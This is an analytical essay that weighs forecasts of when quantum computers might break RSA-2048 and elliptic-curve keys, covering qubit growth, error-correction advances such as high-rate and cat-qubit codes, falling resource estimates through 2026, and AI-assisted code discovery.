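*Quantum Horizon* uses a more flexible hardware model. In it, the number of physical qubits doubles every 1 to 2.5 years, and the number required halves every 4 to 20 years. The model then adds a delay of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and operating them as a working fault-tolerant machine. The forecast still centres near 2052, even though it is for elliptic-curve keys, which are easier to break than RSA-2048. A forecast can therefore be slow even if it allows the requirement to fall. The length of the delay is a judgement, though, since nobody has yet taken a machine through that stage.

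*How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* describes slow growth based on three superconducting machines, with 9 qubits in 2014, 53 in 2019 and 105 in 2024. The number of qubits doubled about every two years over the first interval, but took about five years to double over the second. The paper doesn't fit a law to three points, but it suggests that a million-qubit machine could come several decades after 2030, even if no new obstacle slows progress.

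It also gives a concrete reason to expect new obstacles. Engineers can practically fit about 100,000 superconducting qubits into one of today's dilution refrigerators, which keep the qubits close to absolute zero. A larger machine, such as one with a million qubits, would probably have to link several refrigerators, and the technology for sending quantum information between them is still immature. Progress up to the capacity of one refrigerator therefore doesn't show that further progress will be as easy.

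Companies have also revised some of their faster plans. According to *Timelines*, a chapter in an online textbook, IBM said in 2020 that it would reach a million qubits by 2030. It later planned to reach 100,000 in 2033, although with better error correction.

The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears. They use different measures, but mostly for the same few technologies and for machines built before error correction worked well. If growth changes once error correction becomes routine, they could all be wrong.

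They also provide little information on machines made from neutral atoms, which have been improving faster. Menssen and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the best results and found that the number of qubits doubled about every 14 months, while the gate error rate halved about every 16 months. They think that at those rates, neutral-atom machines could become useful within a decade.

This extrapolation also projects steady progress, but not slow progress. Like Sevilla and Riedel's model, it combines separate records for size and accuracy. Its trend for error rates is also rough, since researchers have changed how they measure them. Still, it shows that predicting steady progress doesn't require predicting a mid-century date.

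### What happens if the code gets cheaper

The main objection to Sevilla and Riedel's forecast is that their index assumes the surface code. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.25. If somebody invented a code that fitted ten equally reliable logical qubits into that machine, the machine would still score 0.25.

Sevilla and Riedel wrote that their dates assume the surface code or something with similar overhead, and they expected such codes to dominate for the foreseeable future. They mentioned that other codes could do better once gate error rates fell below one in a million, but thought error rates might not get that low for a very long time. They did not allow for a code with much lower overhead that worked at ordinary gate error rates.

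Such a code would change the forecast substantially but not overturn it. On the forecast's median path, the score rises from 1 in 2030 to 4,100 in 2050, doubling every 20 months. A tenfold reduction in overhead equals 3.3 doublings, so it would bring the median path forward by five or six years, and the score would reach 4,100 in about 2044 instead of 2050.

An error-correcting code that needs fewer physical qubits saves more time when hardware grows slowly. At Google's pace from 2022 to 2024, the number of qubits doubles every 3.7 years, so a tenfold reduction in overhead saves about 12 years. Better codes should therefore matter more to people who are pessimistic about hardware than to people who are optimistic about it.

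Jaques made similar calculations in his 2025 talk, keeping the 18-month doubling time but changing the technology. Ordinary superconducting qubits with the surface code need about 18 doublings, which leads to 2052. Cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two kinds of error very rare, need about 15, which leads to 2047. A high-rate code with perhaps 14 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 881 for the surface code, needs about ten, which leads to 2039. He had reservations about the last date because such codes need the long-range connections and nobody was sure how best to compute with them.

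The 2052 and 2039 dates differ only because of the code, since both assume the same growth in hardware. The target can also move without a new kind of hardware. Later in 2025, Gidney cut the requirement from 20 million physical qubits to one million, which alone took about six years off Jaques's 2052 date and sixteen off his 2088 date. By Jaques's count, 13.2 doublings were still left, and he noted that the field had not yet shown the exponential growth in qubits it would need.

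The case for steady progress is therefore stronger as a claim about hardware than as a forecast of when RSA-2048 will break. In the 2026 edition of his chart, Jaques was still sceptical about fast progress, but he no longer thought it reasonable to be confident that it wouldn't happen.

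## The case for sudden gains in hardware

Researchers at Google have made two arguments that steady engineering can have abrupt results. Gidney bases his December 2025 argument on the mathematics of error correction. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) base theirs on the fact that the industry has not yet settled on one way to build a quantum computer. Gidney also co-wrote that paper, so these aren't independent opinions.

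### The record for protected bits

Gidney's evidence is a series of experiments by one research group, first at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and later at Google. The group stored an ordinary bit on a quantum chip and protected it with a repetition code. This code corrects bit flips but makes phase flips worse, so it can't protect a qubit.

| Year | Physical qubits | Half-life of the protected bit |
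|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

An ordinary memory chip does far better than any of these. The 2014 experiment mattered because the protected bit outlived both the individual physical qubits and a bit protected by only five of them. Using more imperfect qubits could therefore make up for their poor quality.

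From 2014 to 2023, the half-life doubled about every nine months, approaching one second. A year later it reached hours, a 24,000-fold increase. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken eleven years, so by AI Impacts' measure it is a discontinuity of about ten years.

Gidney explains the shape with his formula L = C × λ^q, in which each extra physical qubit multiplies the lifetime by λ. Google's 2024 experiment gives a realistic value for λ. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports that each increase of two in the repetition code's distance cut the error rate by a factor of 8.4. Each increase required four more physical qubits, two to hold the data and two to check them, so λ was about 1.7.

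At that quality, going from 10 physical qubits to 20 lengthens the lifetime about 200-fold, going from 20 to 40 about 42,000-fold, and going from 40 to 80 about 1.7 billion-fold. Each doubling squares the gain from the previous one, which is why a long period of slow progress is followed by rapid improvement.

### Ceilings

In practice, qubit lifetimes improve less smoothly than the formula predicts because other faults limit them. Gidney gives the example of a laboratory without a backup generator, where no qubit can last longer than the time between power cuts. Installing a generator lets the lifetime rise until another fault limits it.

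One such fault is leakage, in which a superconducting qubit gains too much energy and leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1. Leaked qubits accumulate and ruin the computation unless the machine keeps resetting them. When Google's team turned on leakage removal, a distance-3 surface code hardly changed, but a distance-5 code improved enough to raise the error suppression between the two distances by 35%. A fault that barely affects a small code can therefore hold back a larger one.

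Cosmic rays are harder to deal with. When a high-energy particle hits a chip, vibrations spread through the silicon and break up the electron pairs that carry current in the superconductor. The loose particles, called quasiparticles, can make many qubits lose energy at almost the same time. Error correction relies on errors being mostly independent, so a bigger code gives little protection against such simultaneous errors.

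*Exponential suppression of bit or phase flip errors with repetitive error correction* (2021) reports that going from 5 qubits to 21 cut the error rate more than a hundredfold, but that particle strikes disturbed about 0.5% of the data. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports that in the next experiment, strikes kept the error rate from falling much below one error per million rounds.

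Google's engineers then changed the layers of metal in each qubit to create an energy barrier that is hard for quasiparticles to cross, a technique called gap engineering. Before the change, damaging bursts happened about once every ten seconds. In 2024 the team ran a repetition code for 5.5 hours, or 20 billion rounds, and saw six large bursts. The error rate levelled off at about one error in ten billion rounds.

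An error rate of one in ten billion gives a half-life of about two hours, the last entry in Gidney's record. The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore both at ceilings, and the leap between them is mostly the difference between those ceilings. Gidney likewise credits gap engineering with a 10,000-fold jump, and thinks that without cosmic rays, the 2023 lifetime would have been too long to measure. The record is therefore a poor test of his formula, but better evidence that removing a single fault can produce years of progress at once if the underlying qubits are already good enough.

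The cause of the remaining bursts was unknown in 2024. In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran a repetition code on one part of a Google chip while monitoring the neighboring qubits. They found that quasiparticles that can't cross the barrier still shift the qubits' frequencies for about a millisecond, causing phase errors across part of the chip. They then revised the sequence of control pulses. With the new sequence, an artificial frequency shift of typical size raised the rate of detected errors by 5%, compared with about 35% before, and bursts from real particle strikes shortened to about 10 microseconds.

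That fix may not work for other codes, and the Google researchers think the chips themselves need further changes, such as traps for quasiparticles. *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies* (Pinckney, McJunkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strongly gap-engineered small chips suffered simultaneous errors when exposed to alpha particles. The results support the idea that protons and neutrons from cosmic rays cause much of the remaining problem.

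So far, ceilings have delayed progress by years rather than decades. About three years passed between the 2021 report of particle strikes and the experiment that broke through the first ceiling. Within a year, researchers had a probable cause and a partial remedy for the next ceiling. But the problem gets worse on larger machines: if strikes increase in proportion to a chip's area, one large burst an hour on 72 qubits becomes about four a second on a million qubits.

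### From a protected bit to a logical qubit

Gidney expects logical qubits to follow the same pattern as protected bits. Under his quadrupling rule, the two steps described earlier raise the half-life to three days, and a third raises it to 30 billion years. He admits that this looks ridiculous and that something will limit the half-life (he suggests nuclear war), but says he is serious about the general shape.

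The rule is too optimistic for hardware like Google's 2024 chip. The next table compares Gidney's figures with two estimates from the standard surface-code formula. The first uses that chip's measured rate of improvement, and the second also assumes that engineers halve the physical error rate. The table does not account for any ceilings.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Gidney's rule | Quality of the 2024 chip | Half the physical error rate |
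|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97 | 300 microseconds | 300 microseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| 14 | 391 | 300 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 28 | 1,567 | 3 days | 0.9 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| 56 | 6,271 | 30 billion years | 10 hours | 400,000 years |

The lull and the surge remain after the correction, but at the 2024 chip's quality the surge comes about one quadrupling later. The table also shows that halving the physical error rate, a modest hardware improvement, makes little practical difference to a distance-7 qubit but extends the life of a distance-28 qubit from a second to hours.

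How soon this happens depends heavily on the number of physical qubits, which Gidney simply assumes in his model will double every year. Going from 97 to 1,567 takes four doublings, or four years at his assumed pace but about 15 at Google's pace from 2022 to 2024. However, one excellent logical qubit needs only a thousand or so physical qubits, not a million, so the hardware for this part of the forecast would be much easier to build than a machine that could break RSA-2048.

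The model also holds quality fixed as machines grow. On Google's 2024 chip, the share of checks that detected an error rose from 7.7% at distance 3 to 8.5% at distance 5 and 8.7% at distance 7. The team attributes the rise to edge effects and unwanted interactions between qubits, and expects both to level off in larger processors. When the researchers deliberately added errors, the logical error rate rose with an exponent only about 80% as large as the formula's, probably because some errors were correlated. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that larger codes also did better on an IBM chip, but in patches the experimenters had selected. These results don't rule out a surge, but they make one less automatic than the formula implies.

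A long-lived logical qubit is also only a memory. *Quantum Technologies* (2026), a review of system performance, warns that in a working machine, errors from logical gates, magic-state preparation, leakage and decoding failures usually outweigh storage errors. Gidney's projection doesn't cover most of these other errors.

His five-year forecast is narrower than his chart might suggest. He names three long-standing barriers to large quantum computers (the quality, number and speed of qubits), and the forecast covers only quality. According to Jaques, Gidney puts the chance of serious quantum attacks by 2030 at around 10%. That estimate is consistent with qubits becoming very reliable quite suddenly while machines remain far too small for such attacks. In 2026 Jaques judged that the best chips still had about a thousandth of the physical qubits needed to break elliptic-curve encryption, even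 by the most optimistic estimates.

Gidney has some track record with predictions like this. He had earlier predicted that within five years several technologies would produce logical qubits that were clearly better than their physical ones. In a comment on *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he described that prediction as "very much on track". It was an easier target than the one he has set now.

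### Progress by thresholds

Babbush and colleagues use a model from the study of innovation rather than any particular formula. In this model, a new technology first goes through an "era of ferment", with many competing designs, until one becomes dominant. Early carmakers, for example, tried steam engines, electric batteries and internal combustion. Once internal combustion became dominant, people could follow progress through gradual improvements in measures such as miles per gallon.

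Quantum computing has no dominant design yet. Companies are building qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, particles of light and silicon. Basic operations on atoms and ions are a hundred to a thousand times slower than on superconducting circuits, so two machines with the same number of qubits may have very different abilities. Babbush and colleagues conclude that counting qubits is misleading at this stage. They think progress comes in jumps, when engineers gain a new capability such as bringing error rates below the threshold for error correction or linking separate modules into one computer.

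Zalcman (2026), one of the same researchers, applies this to Google's own chips in the talk *Quantum Era of Ferment*. The chips had 53 qubits in 2019 and 105 in 2024, which *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* treats as evidence of slow growth. Zalcman says the number took five years to double because the effort went into capabilities instead. This argument suits Google, whose qubit count has grown slowly, but it is at least partly right, since no one could have guessed from the 2024 chip's qubit count that it would run error correction below the threshold.

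The case for jumps is weaker than the case against measuring progress by counting qubits. The history of cars supports only the second, because it shows that no single measure suits every competing design but doesn't show that any one design improved in leaps. Hardware can also cross a threshold gradually. Google's error rates fell over several years before its larger error-correcting codes began to outperform its smaller ones, and even then each step up in code distance only about halved the logical error rate.

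The model also doesn't predict how many barriers remain or how long each will take to overcome. A group could be stuck on one, such as linking refrigerators, for a decade. Someone who accepts the model should therefore be less certain about when a large machine will arrive, but has no particular reason to expect one sooner. If one design becomes dominant, the model predicts a return to gradual improvement, which would make extrapolation more reliable than it is now.

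### How much warning a small demonstration gives

Under the threshold model, people who wait for quantum computers to break small keys before replacing their encryption may wait too long. *Brace for impact* (2025) proposes a ladder of public challenges based on elliptic-curve encryption, from 6-bit keys up to the 256-bit keys that Bitcoin uses. Babbush and colleagues doubt that these challenges would give reliable warning. They argue that if a leading group solves all its scaling problems before it breaks a 32-bit key, it may need little more time to break a 256-bit one. They would therefore treat a public break of a 32-bit key as a possible sign that the move to quantum-safe encryption had already failed.

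Babbush and colleagues also expect the field to become more secretive as machines approach that point. Their own paper, for example, gives the resources that an attack would need but withholds the circuits, offering only a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. They think that latecomers might catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs, and that the first sign of a code-breaking machine could be its effects on a blockchain.

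Other researchers agree that small demonstrations are a poor guide to progress. Westerbaan writes in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat* (2026) that by the time a quantum computer factors even a 32-bit number, "we're uncomfortably close" to the end of today's encryption. He notes that Aaronson has compared waiting for factoring records to expecting a small nuclear explosion before a large one.

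The smallest factoring problems are especially misleading measures of progress because their difficulty rises unevenly. A quantum computer factored 15 in 2001, and critics often point out that none has properly factored 21 since. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, compares the circuits for the two numbers. The 2001 calculation used the equivalent of 21 two-qubit gates, while factoring 21 would take 2,405, about 115 times as many, according to the summary in Hackaday's *Why Haven't Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026). A machine without error correction is very unlikely to complete that many gates successfully. Quantum computers could therefore improve a great deal over decades without setting a new factoring record.

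The length of the warning depends on how fast the number of logical qubits grows afterwards. Babbush and colleagues estimate that the number needed is roughly proportional to the length of the key, so going from 32 bits to 256 takes about eight times as many, or three doublings. That gives six years of warning if the number doubles every two years, or two and a half if it doubles every ten months, as in the earlier example where size and quality improve together. The longer calculation also needs more reliable logical qubits, which would add to both figures. "Little time" is therefore a fair description only if the group can expand its machine quickly, as Babbush and colleagues assume when they suppose that it has already solved its scaling problems.

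Factoring records would give little warning even if hardware improved steadily, as the 18-month timeline in Jaques's 2025 talk illustrates. The lack of impressive factoring results so far is therefore not evidence for or against a sudden breakthrough.

### Tracking the thresholds

If progress depends on overcoming barriers, forecasters can watch the barriers. Jaques, who agrees that waiting for factoring records is a mistake, lists three hardware milestones that he considers more informative:

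- a logical state that lasts more than a second, on a surface code or one particular family of high-rate codes;
- a two-qubit gate between surface-code logical qubits, or an efficient way of preparing magic states on that code;
- any high-rate code running on trapped ions or neutral atoms.

These are specific enough to check. By the calculation above, a surface-code qubit that lasts about a second takes roughly 1,600 physical qubits at the quality of Google's 2024 chip, or 400 with half the physical error rate. A group that built one with far fewer would have made a jump in qubit quality or in error-correcting codes.

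Two other papers suggest similar ways to follow progress. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists seven indicators to watch over 18 to 36 months, including whether the logical error rate keeps at least halving each time the code distance increases by two. Each indicator adjusts only one part of the forecast, so a missed target for linking modules doesn't change the assumption about algorithms. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) proposes tests for machines with about 100 logical qubits, starting with an error-corrected calculation that ordinary computers can't match. He describes these tests as stepping stones towards code-breaking.

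This list of milestones is a good answer to the claim that there will be no warning, because a large machine would have to pass most of them first. The list is less useful for barriers that nobody has found yet. Google's researchers found the limit of one error in ten billion rounds only after their codes became good enough to reach it, so no earlier list could have included it. Such surprises usually delay a machine, though, so people who rely on a list of known barriers are more likely to prepare too early than too late.

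Secrecy is the more serious objection, since it could make a machine arrive before anyone outside expects it. Companies that depend on investors have good reasons to announce a working logical gate, but a government programme may not, and even a company might stop publishing as it nears a finished machine. Public milestones are therefore less reliable for the last few years of development than for the early barriers.

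Intermediate milestones can still show that a predicted date is unrealistic. *Brace for impact* compares companies' roadmaps with resource estimates and gives 2027–2033 as the first plausible window for a code-breaking machine. Any publicly developed machine in that window would need long-lived logical qubits and reliable gates between them well before it could run the full calculation. If those arrive late, the earliest dates in the window become unrealistic.

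## The case that better error correction moves the target

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen about a thousandfold since 2012, with almost no change in the assumed hardware.

### The same hardware, a thousandth of the qubits

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 on the same hardware fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and one million in 2025. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists other estimates from those years. It assumes a flat grid of qubits, a gate error rate of 0.1% and one microsecond for each round of error checks. Gidney kept these assumptions in 2025.

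| Date | Physical qubits | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 620 million | 10 days |
| 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days |
| 2017 | 230 million | 3.7 days |
| February 2019 | 170 million | 1 day |
| May 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | under 1 million | 5 days |

The older entries are only roughly comparable. The 2010 and February 2019 estimates assume rounds four or five times faster, and the 2017 estimate lets any two qubits interact. A 2009 estimate of 6.5 billion physical qubits running for more than a year would make the fall look even steeper, but Gidney leaves it off his chart because its assumptions are too different.

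From 2012 to 2025 the requirement halved about every 15 months, faster than transistor counts doubled under Moore's law. But it fell unevenly. It dropped about sixfold in the six and a half years to February 2019, then more than eightfold in the next three months, which would have taken about eight years at the earlier pace. The best estimate on this hardware then stayed at about 20 million qubits for six years, until Gidney cut it twentyfold.

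Whether the 2025 result was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with, as it did with the warships. It looks like a huge jump after six flat years. But extending a line through the 2012 and May 2019 estimates gives 600,000 to 700,000 physical qubits for 2025, so Gidney's figure of about 900,000 was slightly worse than the trend. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but the record looks more like steps along a steep line than a series of surprises.

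This is a serious problem for forecasts that hold the requirement fixed, such as Sevilla and Riedel's. The hardware model in *Quantum Horizon* lets the requirement halve every 4 to 20 years, but even that is much slower than the improvement in the RSA-2048 record.

### Leaner arithmetic and cheaper storage

Up to 2019, most of the reduction came from better algorithms. Gidney and Ekerå recalculated the resources older circuits would need with up-to-date surface-code methods, measured in qubit-days, the number of physical qubits multiplied by the runtime in days. The 2012 circuit needed 850 million qubit-days and the most efficient of the older circuits needed 160 million, while their own needed 5.9 million. They had found ways to merge many multiplications into lookups in small tables and to do more of the work in parallel.

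The 2025 cut came about equally from algorithms and error correction. Gidney's algorithm built on a 2024 method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. It replaces arithmetic on very long numbers with many small calculations and keeps only an approximate result, so the long intermediate values never have to be stored in quantum memory. The new method needs only a little over half of the 2,048 logical qubits that researchers had widely assumed were the minimum for factoring a 2,048-bit number.

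The original version of the method needed about a thousand times as many operations as earlier work, which made it impractically slow. Gidney reduced that to about twice as many. His design uses at most 1,409 logical qubits for the calculation itself, compared with about 6,200 in 2019.

The other factor of about five comes from using fewer physical qubits for each logical one. At the busiest point of the calculation, 1,280 of the 1,409 logical qubits are idle. Gidney adds a second layer of checks across groups of idle qubits, so each one can use a smaller patch of the chip. An idle logical qubit then takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. Without this denser storage, the same design would need about 2.1 million physical qubits instead of 0.9 million.

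The rest of the saving comes from magic states. A more efficient way of preparing them shrinks each "factory" to a tenth of its former area, and the 2025 design has six factories, compared with 28 in the fastest 2019 design.

Fewer factories also make the computation slower, which is one reason the runtime rose from eight hours to five days. Total qubit-days fell only from 5.9 million to about 4.5 million. The 2025 result is still more than a simple exchange of time for space, because that exchange was not available in 2019. Gidney and Ekerå's slowest design ran for six days and still needed 16 million physical qubits.

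Gidney saw no way to cut the number of physical qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, and so far he has been right. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that dominate the calculation. On Gidney's hardware model, their design still needs just under a million physical qubits and runs in 2.7 days, compared with 3.1 days for Gidney's settings under the same accounting.

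### How high-rate codes pack in more logical qubits

The largest savings since then come from replacing the surface code in some or all of the machine. Each independent check in an error-correcting code puts one constraint on the data qubits, which hold the stored information. The number of logical qubits the code can hold is the number of data qubits minus the number of independent checks.

A surface-code patch has one fewer check than it has data qubits, so it holds one logical qubit, however large it is. A high-rate code has fewer checks per data qubit. The table compares a surface code of distance 24 with two high-rate codes from the 2026 estimates. It lists the last code's distance as at most 24 because the code's designers have only an upper limit.

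| Code | Data qubits | Independent checks | Logical qubits | Data qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code | 576 | 575 | 1 | 576 |
| Generalised bicycle code | 510 | 494 | 16 | 32 |
| Lifted-product code | 5,278 | 3,798 | 1,480 | 3.6 |

A real machine also needs qubits to carry out the checks, which roughly doubles the first two figures.

With fewer checks, each one has to do more to catch the same errors. In high-rate codes, every data qubit helps protect many logical qubits at once. Each check still involves only a few qubits, but they can be far apart, so these codes need long-range connections.

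Sharing also makes computation harder. On a surface-code machine, a program can operate on one logical qubit by working on its patch. In a high-rate code, the logical qubits in a block overlap, so the machine needs extra qubits and more complex measurements to operate on just one. Storage figures like those in the table therefore overstate the saving for a whole computer.

### The estimates of 2026

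Five papers published between February and October 2026 estimate the resources needed to break RSA-2048 on different hardware. They mostly reuse the arithmetic of Gidney's 2025 paper, so their estimates differ mainly because they assume different error-correcting codes and machines.

The February estimate comes from *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum. The design uses the generalised bicycle code for both memory and computation, and needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. That number depends heavily on how fast the machine runs its checks. If a round of checks takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, finishing in a month requires 9.5 million physical qubits at the same error rate, because the machine must do far more work in parallel.

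In September, the company adapted the design to superconducting chips, whose connections are fixed when the chip is made. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Cohen, 2026) limits each qubit to eight connections, which raises the total to about 120,000.

The year's lowest qubit estimate needs the most careful reading. It comes from Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Oratomic, a start-up in the field. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* proposes a machine that moves neutral atoms during the computation so that distant qubits can interact. The 10,000 in the title is for breaking ECC-256, not RSA-2048.

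For RSA-2048, the two smallest designs from Cain and colleagues need 11,033 and 13,255 physical qubits. The smaller one would take about a century. The larger one takes about an eighth of a second for each of the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit, or about 27 years in total. A more practical version needs about 102,000 physical qubits and 97 days. Cain and colleagues call that estimate preliminary because it assumes the machine can perform more than a thousand Toffoli gates at once.

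Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, choose codes more conservatively. They use a high-rate code only for memory and the surface code for computation, because they expect computing with high-rate codes to be slow. Their machine has one memory module and six processing modules. Their main finding is that the links between modules add only about 10% to the runtime. They warn that the study is not meant to predict accurately what factoring RSA-2048 will require, since hardware and error correction are changing from month to month.

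The October estimate uses a different type of qubit, the cat qubit. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob, estimate 22,593 physical qubits and 3.14 days. Adding energy to a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips become only proportionally more common. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, a repetition code can correct the phase flips, and the size of that code grows in proportion to the code distance rather than to the square of the distance.

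The repetition code alone brings the total down to 49,649. Storing the data in a high-rate code reduces it to 22,593. Most of the saving therefore comes from the qubit, and the high-rate code adds a further factor of about two.

| Estimate | Hardware and code | Error rate | One round of checks | Physical qubits | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, May 2025 | Superconducting grid; surface code | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | 897,864 | 5 days |
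| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | No particular hardware; generalised bicycle code | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | under 100,000 | about 1 month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Movable atoms; lifted-product and other high-rate codes | slightly under 0.1% | 1 millisecond | 13,255 or about 102,000 | about 27 years or 97 days |
| Xue and Covey, May 2026 | Linked modules of atoms; surface code with high-rate memory | 0.1% | about 1 millisecond | about 500,000 | 10% longer than on a single module |
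| Webster and colleagues, September 2026 | Superconducting, eight fixed connections; generalised bicycle code | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | about 120,000 | 1 month |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat qubits; high-rate code for phase flips | 0.05% for phase flips, no bit flips | 1 microsecond | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

These figures do not belong on the same line as the constant-hardware series. A line from a million in 2025 to 23,000 in 2026 would show a fortyfold fall in 17 months, but the two machines use different qubits. Babbush and colleagues leave such estimates off Google's chart for this reason.

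The number of physical qubits is also a poor measure of the total resources a design needs. The February design uses about a ninth as many qubits as Gidney's but takes about six times as long, so it uses about 3 million qubit-days, compared with 4.5 million for his. The cat-qubit design uses only about 70,000 qubit-days, a far larger improvement, but it rests on the boldest assumption in the table.

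"No bit flips" means in practice that a single cat qubit goes about 100 years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only about an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a second layer of protection raises the total to about 45,000 physical qubits, still a twentieth of Gidney's figure. Doubling the phase-flip rate to 0.1% matters much less, giving 25,673 physical qubits and 3.63 days.

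All six are calculations about machines that nobody has built, and some of those machines may be harder to build than a larger machine that uses the surface code.

### A result without its circuit

In March 2026, Google reported a similar advance for ECC-256 on ordinary superconducting hardware. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about 20 minutes, or in about nine if the machine does half the work in advance. They call this a nearly 20-fold reduction in physical qubits. But the earlier estimate of about 9 million was for a machine that computes with light, so part of the difference may come from the hardware. Comparing only the logical circuits, they find roughly a tenfold improvement.

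Google's researchers had previously published their factoring circuits in full. This time they withheld the circuits, arguing that detailed plans could help attackers. They still published the totals, because people who overestimate what an attack requires may put off replacing their encryption.

They released a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits. This is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size for the step of the algorithm that needs the most resources, and that the circuit gave correct results in tests on 9,000 random inputs. It does not cover the conversion from logical to physical qubits.

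A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the software that checks it. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a proof of a much better circuit, though no such circuit existed. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. Still, if Google had published the circuit, anyone could have counted its gates.

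Withholding the circuit also makes the public record less useful for forecasting. Outsiders can see that the required resources fell, but they can't work out which ideas were responsible or whether those ideas could reduce them further. They can't improve the circuit either. Later papers may have the same gap. Cain and colleagues, for example, base their ECC-256 runtimes on Google's totals, so their readers can't examine the circuit behind those runtimes.

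If more groups follow Google, published estimates will become upper limits on the resources that the best-informed researchers think an attack would need. A few years without a new estimate would no longer suggest that progress had stopped, and the next one could combine several unpublished steps into one apparent jump. The practice is not universal so far, as the February and October estimates for RSA-2048 both came with detailed descriptions of their methods.

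### AI in the search for codes

Babbush and colleagues note that AI has sped up the search for better codes. Finding a good high-rate code is difficult because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with their size and very few work well. According to *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026), researchers have mostly relied on expert intuition, random sampling or checking every small case. Earlier AI methods produced individual codes of a fixed size, which doesn't help much when a machine needs a far larger one.

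In the newer systems, language models write and revise short programs that generate families of codes. In *Multi-agent discovery of practical quantum LDPC codes* (2026), some AI agents propose directions and review each other's proposals, another records what has worked, and others write the programs and test the results.

The clearest published result is in *OmniQEC* (July 2026), which describes a system that proposes codes, designs the circuits for their checks and simulates how well they correct errors. The system's codes outperformed two standard high-rate codes at totals of 98 and 240 physical qubits. Simulating the whole process matters because a code that works well in theory can perform badly once the checks themselves introduce errors.

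The pace of code searches has picked up. *Large Language Model-Guided Discovery of Weight-Five Bivariate Bicycle Codes* (October 2026) cites six other automated code searches published since January, four of them using language models. It looks for codes whose checks each involve only five qubits, which would make them easier to wire.

AI is helping with the arithmetic too. Sharma and Lau build partly on work by Li and colleagues, who used a language model to guide the design of factoring circuits. This cut the number of Toffoli gates from 6.5 billion in Gidney's paper to under a billion. The new circuits use more logical qubits, so they reduce the number of operations but not the size of the machine.

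AI can find better codes of modest size, but this evidence does not yet show that it has changed the forecast. The two standard codes that OmniQEC beat hold 12 logical qubits each, while breaking RSA-2048 takes about 1,400. Beating a code of that size is also very different from achieving a 20-fold cut. AI would most likely make improvements more frequent, so the requirement would fall faster and more smoothly.

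### What a cut is worth in years

A cut in the requirement saves the time that hardware would otherwise have needed to grow by the same factor:

years saved = doubling time × log₂(size of the cut)

The 20-fold cut in the number of physical qubits needed, made in 2025, eliminated 4.3 doublings. Those doublings would take about 6.5 years if the number of physical qubits doubled every 18 months, and about 16 years at Google's pace from 2022 to 2024.

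A single paper can move a date extrapolated from a shallow slope by more than a decade, even though such a forecast may seem cautious. If the forecast date is late, it should come with a wide range that extends mostly toward earlier dates, because a published method's resource requirements don't rise again unless somebody finds a mistake in it or its hardware assumptions fail.

The number of qubits on Google's leading chips only roughly doubled from 2019 to 2024. Over nearly the same period, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved 4.3 times. Measured by qubit numbers alone, about four-fifths of the progress towards the target came from theory. This measure leaves out the improvement in the quality of Google's qubits, without which having more of them would have been little use.

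The requirement can't keep falling at this rate for long. If it kept halving every 15 months from Gidney's figure, it would drop below 1,400 physical qubits in about 2037, fewer than the logical qubits in his design. The smallest atomic designs already use fewer than ten physical qubits for each logical one. Cain and colleagues think better codes might halve their totals again, but much larger savings would require more compact algorithms and more accurate hardware.

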